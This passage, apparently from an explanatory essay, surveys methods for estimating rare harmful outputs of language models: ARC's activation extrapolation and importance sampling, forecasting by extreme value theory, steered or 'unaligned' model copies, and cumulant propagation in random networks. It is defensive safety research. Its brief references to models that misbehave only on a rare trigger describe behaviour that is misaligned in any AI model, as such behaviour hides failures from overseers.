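Results varied more between distributions than the averages show. On a list of words whose initials spell "ARCTHEORY", MHIS had a loss of 0.55 with the four-layer model, while no other method got below 2.19. On Spanish words, QLD beat MHIS at all three model sizes. But QLD was the best method in only one of the 24 combinations of model and distribution. This was Spanish words on the one-layer model, where its loss was 1.56, compared with 1.64 for ITGIS.

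When Wu and Hilton gave QLD many more than 2^16 samples, its loss fell and then levelled off, still above the losses of the importance sampling methods. Extra samples should eliminate the error from an uneven split between a and b, so they attribute the remaining error to the independence assumption. This is discouraging for layer-by-layer modeling, which makes a similar approximation at every layer, although a better family of distributions might reduce the error.

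### The case for activation extrapolation

Wu and Hilton remained more interested in activation extrapolation, because importance sampling is at least as hard as finding an input that causes the failure. For a model that computes SHA-256, for example, ITGIS and MHIS would return zero, whereas the presumption of independence gives 2^-256. QLD would also fail, because its smallest positive estimate is 1/n², or about 2 × 10^-10, which is far larger than 2^-256 (about 10^-77). The example therefore supports estimating probabilities from a model's structure, but not QLD in particular.

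Their other reason concerns training the model to lower the estimate, which is easiest if the estimate varies smoothly with the weights. Training against an importance sampling estimate is essentially adversarial training. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) describes RePULSe, a related method that searches for outputs instead of inputs. It learns to sample outputs that a reward function scores poorly, then trains the model to make them less likely. Activation extrapolation involves no such search, so lowering its estimates could reduce failures that nobody can find. Wu and Hilton did not try this. QLD would need to be modified first, because its estimate is a fraction of samples, which changes in jumps as the weights change.

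The closest existing technique is latent adversarial training, which looks for small changes to the activations that cause bad behaviour and trains the model to resist them. According to ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, a companion post to the paper, this amounts to sampling from a simple activation model made up of the recorded activations plus Gaussian noise. More advanced sampling methods might have beaten ITGIS and MHIS, according to the same post, so the comparison probably understates what searching can achieve.

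### Limits of the benchmark

The experiments use prompts made of independent tokens, unlike real prompts. ITGIS requires this independence and MHIS is much easier to run with it, but QLD and GLD would work with any distribution that can be sampled. Testing for a single output token is also unrealistic, because a developer worried about one token could simply block it, whereas a harmful plan takes many tokens and perhaps many actions. The models are tiny by current standards, with at most four layers.

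The fit ax^c + b requires true probabilities for similar events, which nobody would have in practice. It also hides failures, since it turns every estimate of zero into the constant b, a reasonable guess learned from the other tokens. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) scored the unadjusted estimates on the same benchmark, using a loss that stays finite at zero. ITGIS and MHIS often returned zero for the rarest tokens. QLD avoided this but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens.

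Parulekar and Liu also introduced a form of activation extrapolation called GA-AMLS. It fits a distribution to the final activations, moves samples from that distribution towards the target token through a series of thresholds, and multiplies the probabilities of passing each threshold. For example, if half the samples pass at every threshold, 20 thresholds give a probability of about one in a million. When the loss treated overestimates and underestimates about equally, GA-AMLS beat QLD on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with it on the two-layer model. QLD did better under the Itakura–Saito loss because that loss penalizes overestimates only lightly. The choice between the two methods therefore depends on whether a missed danger is worse than a false alarm.

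GA-AMLS uses a Student-t distribution, which has heavier tails than a Gaussian. In tuning tests, Gaussian versions had a loss about five times higher at the median, which suggests that a Gaussian models the tails poorly even in these small transformers. GA-AMLS still treats the whitened activations as independent. It can also reach activations that no input would produce, and Neyman raised the same objection to joint models of all layers.

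The reference probabilities are uncertain for rare tokens. A token with probability 10^-9 should appear about four times in 2^32 samples, which gives a standard error of about 48%. Parulekar and Liu found this error small compared with the methods' errors, but large enough to affect scores on the rarest tokens.

### Estimators for longer outputs

Since 2025, researchers have turned to estimating failure rates for whole responses, often from larger models. Most fix the prompt and estimate how often randomly sampled responses fail. Wu and Hilton instead study random inputs, where the input determines the output. A model that misbehaves only in response to a rare trigger could look safe on every fixed prompt that lacks the trigger.

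Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) varied both the prompts and the outputs in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. For each prompt in a random test set, they measured the probability p that a sampled output shows the harmful behaviour, and converted it to a score, −ln(−ln p). According to extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, the logarithm of the fraction of prompts above a given score should follow a straight line among the highest scores. They fitted this line to the ten highest scores and extended it to larger numbers of prompts. When they used 900 prompts to predict the highest p among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the actual value.

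Their method can estimate the probability of a failure without producing it. In most tests, they calculated how likely a Claude model was to write a particular harmful text. But someone has to specify that text, and the forecast assumes that the test prompts resemble those in deployment. If none of the ten prompts contains a rare trigger, the forecast would not reveal it.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) applied importance sampling to a model's outputs for a fixed prompt in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They made a less safe copy of the model by adding a vector to its activations, sampled responses from the copy, and reweighted them by their probability under the original. The estimate is zero unless the copy produces harmful responses. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, and could estimate probabilities of around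 10^-4 from 500 responses. Their reference values came from only 10,000 responses per prompt, so they could not check estimates far below 10^-4. They also found that harmless-looking rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one prompt is a poor guide to the risk in deployment.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, also fixed the prompt, but changed the model's weights to make the failure more common. Training the altered model requires only a smoother measure that tends to rise as the failure becomes more likely, but the final estimate requires examples of the failure from the altered model. They tested the method on GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter version of Gemma-2, using events with probabilities as low as 10^-9 that they could verify independently.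 For the simplest events, which involved particular tokens, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling at probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-7. Its main weakness is that the altered model may learn only some of the ways to fail, and this may not be apparent from the samples.

Two other methods sample outputs for a fixed prompt without building an unsafe model, but both still have to generate outputs that fail. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that periodically copies unfinished responses that look likely to fail and drops some of the others, adjusting the responses' weights to keep the estimate unbiased. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that repeatedly rewrites the end of a response, favouring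 changes that make the response more extreme. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues tested their method on a small model that writes children's stories, where the distributions of text difficulty and of the responses' log-probabilities were strongly non-Gaussian. In their own comparison, Yang and colleagues found that this method produced no examples of events with probabilities below about 10^-5.

Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, combined sampling with extrapolation. They mixed the logits of Qwen 3 4B with those of a version that no longer refuses harmful requests. For each fixed prompt, they measured how often the mixtures complied and found that the logarithm of this rate fell roughly in a straight line as the original model's share increased. Extending the line gives an estimate for the original model without needing it to comply, although some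 of the mixtures must. The saving of up to 30 times is for distinguishing prompts with which the original complied at least once in 100,000 attempts from prompts with which it never did, a simpler task than estimating a probability. The straight line is an empirical pattern, and they warn that it may not hold in other settings.

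## More detailed activation models for random networks

All the estimators in those experiments rely on sampled runs. In 2025, ARC returned to describing the activations at every layer without running the network, but with the more modest aim of estimating a network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling does with the same amount of computation. This includes estimating the probability of catastrophe, which is the average output of the detector C. Wilson Wu, Lecomte and colleagues achieved this in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (May 2026) for wide, randomly weighted multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the standard layered design. (Gabriel Wu, who wrote the earlier paper with Hilton, is a different person.)

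### The matching sampling principle

The idea behind this work is the matching sampling principle, which ARC set out in *Competing with sampling* (2025). It is a conjecture that every network architecture has a mechanistic estimator at least as good as sampling. The estimator receives the network's weights and an explanation of their structure, which can be about as long as the list of weights and need not make sense to a person. Averaging 1/ε² random runs gives an expected squared error of ε² times the variance of the output, and the estimator must do at least as well in about the same time.

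"Mechanistic" has no formal definition, but ARC illustrates it with a network that takes n-bit inputs. Suppose a rough analysis of the network suggests an average output of 0, but the network returns 1 on all 100 inputs tested. Sampling would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator would give 100/2^n, because nothing in the analysis implies that the other inputs behave like those 100. It could give 1 only with an explanation of why the network always returns 1.

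The principle rests on the unproven intuition that any difference sampling can detect should have a cause in the network's structure. Suppose a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 on 49% of inputs, when a simple analysis predicts 50%. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference. If the output depends on only ten of the bits, an estimator given this explanation can check all 1,024 settings of those bits. The conjecture is bold, and Wilson Wu and colleagues note that it would allow someone to estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another without having them play.

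ARC also hoped that mechanistic estimators could always do slightly better than sampling. Researchers could then have searched for estimators that met this formal condition, without having to define "mechanistic". In *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) report that an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample, which they verified with the proof checker Lean. The counterexample does not contradict the matching sampling principle, and they regard it as only a small setback for that conjecture.

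### Adding cumulants to the Gaussian

Wilson Wu and colleagues used cumulant propagation, which extends covariance propagation beyond means and covariances. The third-order cumulant of activations X, Y and Z, with means a, b and c, is

κ[X, Y, Z] = E[(X − a)(Y − b)(Z − c)].

If all three activations in a third-order cumulant are the same, dividing the cumulant by the cube of that activation's standard deviation gives its skewness, which is positive when the distribution has a longer tail on the right. A fourth-order cumulant is the average product of four activations' deviations from their means, minus the part that their covariances account for. All cumulants above second order are zero for a Gaussian, so they measure how far a distribution departs from one.

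The sum of two ReLUs shows how much a third-order cumulant can help. In that example, the matched Gaussian put the probability of an output above 5 about a thousand times too low. The output has a skewness of about 1.16. A standard third-order correction estimates the probability of exceeding a threshold t standard deviations above the mean as

Q(t) + (skewness/6)(t² − 1)φ(t),

where Q(t) is the Gaussian tail probability and φ(t) is the height of the standard bell curve. A threshold of 5 corresponds to t ≈ 5.09, and the estimate rises from 1.8 × 10^-7 to about 4.7 × 10^-6. This is still some 43 times too low. The correction works well closer to the mean, giving 0.017 for an output above 3, where the true probability is 0.018. For an output above 7, the estimate is about 150,000 times too low.

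The correction fails far from the mean because it multiplies the matched Gaussian density by a polynomial, so the estimated tail still shrinks nearly as fast as the Gaussian's and much faster than the true tail. Adding any fixed number of further cumulants would leave the same problem at a high enough threshold.

Wide networks are easier to model because a sum of many weakly related activations is closer to Gaussian. For example, the sum of 256 independent ReLUs has a skewness of only about 0.10.

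Cumulant propagation also follows Xu's suggestion to drop the requirement of a valid probability distribution. In the two-ReLU example, the third-order formula gives a negative probability density more than about 2.3 standard deviations below the mean, but the tail estimate is still usable.

### The algorithm

The user chooses K, the highest order of cumulant to track. The algorithm then has four steps:

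1. Start with independent standard Gaussian inputs, whose cumulants are all 0 except for the variances.
2. At each weight matrix W, transform the cumulants exactly. For third-order cumulants, the new entry for neurons a, b and c is the sum of W_ai W_bj W_ck κ_ijk over all i, j and k.
3. At each activation function, use Hermite expansions to approximate the new cumulants from the old ones.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the output, and return the estimated means.

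A Hermite expansion expresses a function as a weighted sum of the polynomials 1, z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z and so on. These polynomials are uncorrelated when z is a standard Gaussian, so stopping the sum at degree k gives the degree-k approximation with the lowest mean squared error. The algorithm makes a separate expansion for each neuron, based on its estimated mean and variance.

For two standard Gaussians with covariance ρ, the expansion gives the covariance after ReLU as

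ρ/4 + ρ²/(4π) + smaller terms.

In a random network of width n, the covariance between two different neurons is typically about 1/√n, or 1/16 at width 256, so the first term alone is about 2% too low. But for a neuron's variance, ρ is 1, and the first term gives 0.25 when the true value is 0.341. Making the network wider doesn't reduce this error.

The same problem affects any higher-order cumulant in which a neuron appears more than once, such as κ[X, X, Y]. Wilson Wu and colleagues handle these separately by expanding powers of the activation function, such as ReLU(z)², as well as the function itself. With K = 2, this means calculating the variances of a Gaussian after ReLU exactly while approximating the covariances between different neurons. Kuang and Lin also calculate those covariances exactly, which would make little difference in wide random networks. When K is odd, the algorithm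 also tracks one number that summarizes the largest cumulants of order K + 1. For K = 1, this number is the sum of the variances.

In networks with four hidden layers, the full algorithm's mean squared error fell roughly in proportion to 1/n^K as the width n grew. Without these adjustments, the error stopped falling, and the algorithm was no longer competitive with sampling.

Tracking more cumulants takes a lot of computation. At width 256, there are about 2.8 million distinct third-order cumulants, and the basic algorithm takes time proportional to n^(K+1). For K of 3 or more, a factorized version stores the highest-order cumulants more compactly and gives the same answer in time proportional to n^K.

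### Accuracy against sampling

Wilson Wu and colleagues proved that the basic algorithm is about as fast as sampling at the same accuracy, and that the factorized version is faster by a factor of order n, the network's width. Both algorithms reach a mean squared error of order ε², averaged over random networks. Sampling needs about 1/ε² runs of about n² operations each, so it takes time of order n²/ε², as does the basic algorithm. The factorized version takes time of order n/ε².

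The theorems assume independent Gaussian weights with variance 2/n, a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions. They don't cover ReLU, which is not a polynomial, but Wilson Wu and colleagues expect the results to extend to it. The faster running time requires fairly high accuracy, with ε² at most of order 1/n². In both theorems, ε can shrink no faster than some fixed power of 1/n.

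The algorithms were tested on ReLU networks, with the true averages measured from about 17 billion samples per network. With one hidden layer, the algorithm is exact. At width 256, the factorized versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and around 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, they did worse than sampling once K reached 4. Quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which spreads its inputs more evenly, improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of only 1 to 10.

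The algorithms do poorly in deep or narrow networks, where increasing K can make the estimate worse. Wilson Wu and colleagues conjecture that the mean squared error, relative to the output's variance, is at most proportional to (L/n)^K for L hidden layers. The relative error of sampling does not grow with depth.

These comparisons count arithmetic operations, not elapsed time. Measured by elapsed time, the algorithms still beat sampling in networks with two hidden layers, but generally by a smaller margin, and in deeper networks they were often slower. Wilson Wu and colleagues attribute this largely to inefficient Python code that performs a small fraction of the operations but takes most of the time.

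### The rare-event test

To test the algorithm on rare events, Wilson Wu and colleagues took networks of width 256 with four hidden layers and replaced the last ReLU with a function that returns 1 if its input is above 3 and 0 otherwise. Each final neuron's average output is then the probability that its input exceeds 3. They used the factorized version with K = 3, which needed about as much computation as N = 5,695 samples. Across 205 random seeds, they grouped the probabilities by size and divided the root mean squared error in each group by the group's root mean squared probability.

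The algorithm's relative error was under 30% for probabilities 100 times lower than 1/N, or about 2 in a million. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, ARC says only that the algorithm "sometimes" achieves this. The algorithm beat all the baselines down to probabilities nearly 10,000 times lower than 1/N, or about 2 in 100 million. Below that, no method did much better than always answering zero.

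There were four baselines:

- ordinary sampling
- a Gaussian with a sampled mean and variance, similar to Wu and Hilton's Gaussian Logit Difference
- a third-order correction that also used a sampled third cumulant
- always answering zero

For probabilities below 1/N, the third-order correction was the second most accurate method, followed by the Gaussian, always estimating zero, and ordinary sampling. Including the third cumulant therefore helped, and propagating it through the network was more accurate than estimating it from samples. Propagating only the mean and variance gave results similar to the sampled Gaussian, so most of the sampled Gaussian's error came from ignoring the higher cumulants.

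The baselines did not include importance sampling, which had beaten activation extrapolation in Wu and Hilton's experiments, so the test does not show that cumulant propagation is better than searching for the rare event. The rare events were also accidental features of random networks. A harmful behaviour that depends on a complicated trigger could be much harder to detect from a few low-order cumulants.

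### Training with the estimates

The estimates vary smoothly with the weights, so gradient descent can minimize them directly. Wilson Wu and colleagues call this mechanistic training. They tested it by training a student network of width 8 to imitate a random teacher of width 16, both with four hidden layers. They used cumulant propagation with K = 2 to estimate the average squared difference between the two networks' outputs, and reduced this estimate over 256 training steps.

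This "mechanistic distillation" worked, but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training with similar computation per step, possibly because the errors in ordinary training are random and can average out over many steps, while cumulant propagation makes systematic errors. The method's guarantees also apply only to random networks, and the student stops being random as it learns.

The experiment did not test training against rare failures, the main reason for ARC's interest. Such training would help only if the estimate stayed accurate as the network changed.

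### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

ARC and the contest platform AIcrowd ran a public competition in 2026 to improve on these algorithms. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, ARC acknowledged that its methods "break down as the depth grows" and said it was very confident that they could be improved. Entrants had to estimate the average activations in the last layer of random ReLU networks within a fixed budget of arithmetic operations, and could use any method, including sampling. The score was the mean squared error multiplied by the fraction of the budget used, with a minimum multiplier so that an inaccurate method could not win by using very few operations.

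Phase 1 began on 18 June with networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep (AIcrowd, *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE*, 2026). The budget was enough to run each network about 65,000 times. The best methods tended to be variations of sampling (AIcrowd, *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, 2026). For Phase 2, the organizers made the networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep, partly to make cumulant propagation more competitive. Submissions closed on 17 October and winners were due on 15 November, but no Phase 2 results could be found as of early December.

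Two entrants investigated why propagation struggled at 32 layers. In *Stabilizing Cumulant Propagation at Depth 32*, Henry (2026) ran ARC's code with K = 2 on 40 of the contest's networks. The code's mean squared error was 6.3 × 10^-5, about 39 times that of Henry's sampling-based entry. However, K = 2 uses only about 1% of the budget, so the two methods were not compared at equal compute.

*Sampling-Free Estimation of Deep ReLU Activations* (Pepper, 2026) compares quasi-Monte Carlo sampling with a method that propagates means, covariances and some third-order information, using the same number of operations for each. The propagation method, which included corrections learned from about 500,000 random networks, had an error of about 1.6 × 10^-5, roughly four times that of sampling. Tracking every third-order cumulant would have taken 1.4 to 3.4 times as many operations as the comparison allowed.

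Errors build up from layer to layer. When Henry gave the last layer's update the true means and covariances, its error was 1.2 × 10^-6, but the full chain of updates had an error about 50 times higher. Correcting the means at every layer removed nearly all of the extra error. Correcting only the covariances made the result worse, because errors in the covariances had partly cancelled errors in the means. Xu had objected that layer-by-layer methods treat their errors as unrelated, and these measurements show that the errors are related even in random networks.

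Greater width can partly offset the effect of this depth. The forum thread *Bitter-lesson-pilled sampling-free propagator yielding 1.5e-5 raw MSE* compares an analytic method with matched Monte Carlo sampling. At 32 layers, the median ratio of the analytic method's squared error to sampling's was 3.24 at width 64, 1.04 at width 256 and 0.34 at width 1,024.

### Trained networks

Cumulant propagation works in wide random networks because the weights have no particular relationship to the activations they combine. The weighted sums are therefore close to Gaussian, and low-order cumulants capture most of the deviation. Training selects weights for their combined effect, so this is no longer guaranteed. ARC expects particular higher-order cumulants to matter much more in trained networks, but tracking every higher-order cumulant would take too much computation. Read's pseudorandom function is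 an extreme case because the relationship it creates may not appear in any low-order cumulant.

ARC compares its plan to a proof by induction. Random networks are the base case, and the inductive step would update the estimator after each step of training. The estimator would receive "advice" about which higher-order relationships to track, and an algorithm running alongside training would keep this advice up to date. In ARC's version of the matching sampling principle for trained networks, finding the explanation takes at most roughly as much computation as training, so the total computation would at most roughly double. The plan is a more specific form of Xu's proposal for a second process that records what training adds.

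The advice could be a structured probability distribution over weights, chosen so that the trained weights look like a random draw from it. The estimator could then treat the remaining variation as random. ARC does not think this works exactly as stated. For example, if a network first scrambles its weights with a function that is hard to reverse, the useful structure may be in the scrambled result rather than in the weights.

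The input distribution is another obstacle. Wilson Wu and colleagues start from a Gaussian with a known formula, whereas the prompts that people send to a chatbot are available only as examples. A mechanistic estimator cannot simply rely on other prompts resembling those examples. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) lists handling distributions known only through examples as a separate requirement of ARC's plan, along with finding structure during training and defining which behaviour to reward.
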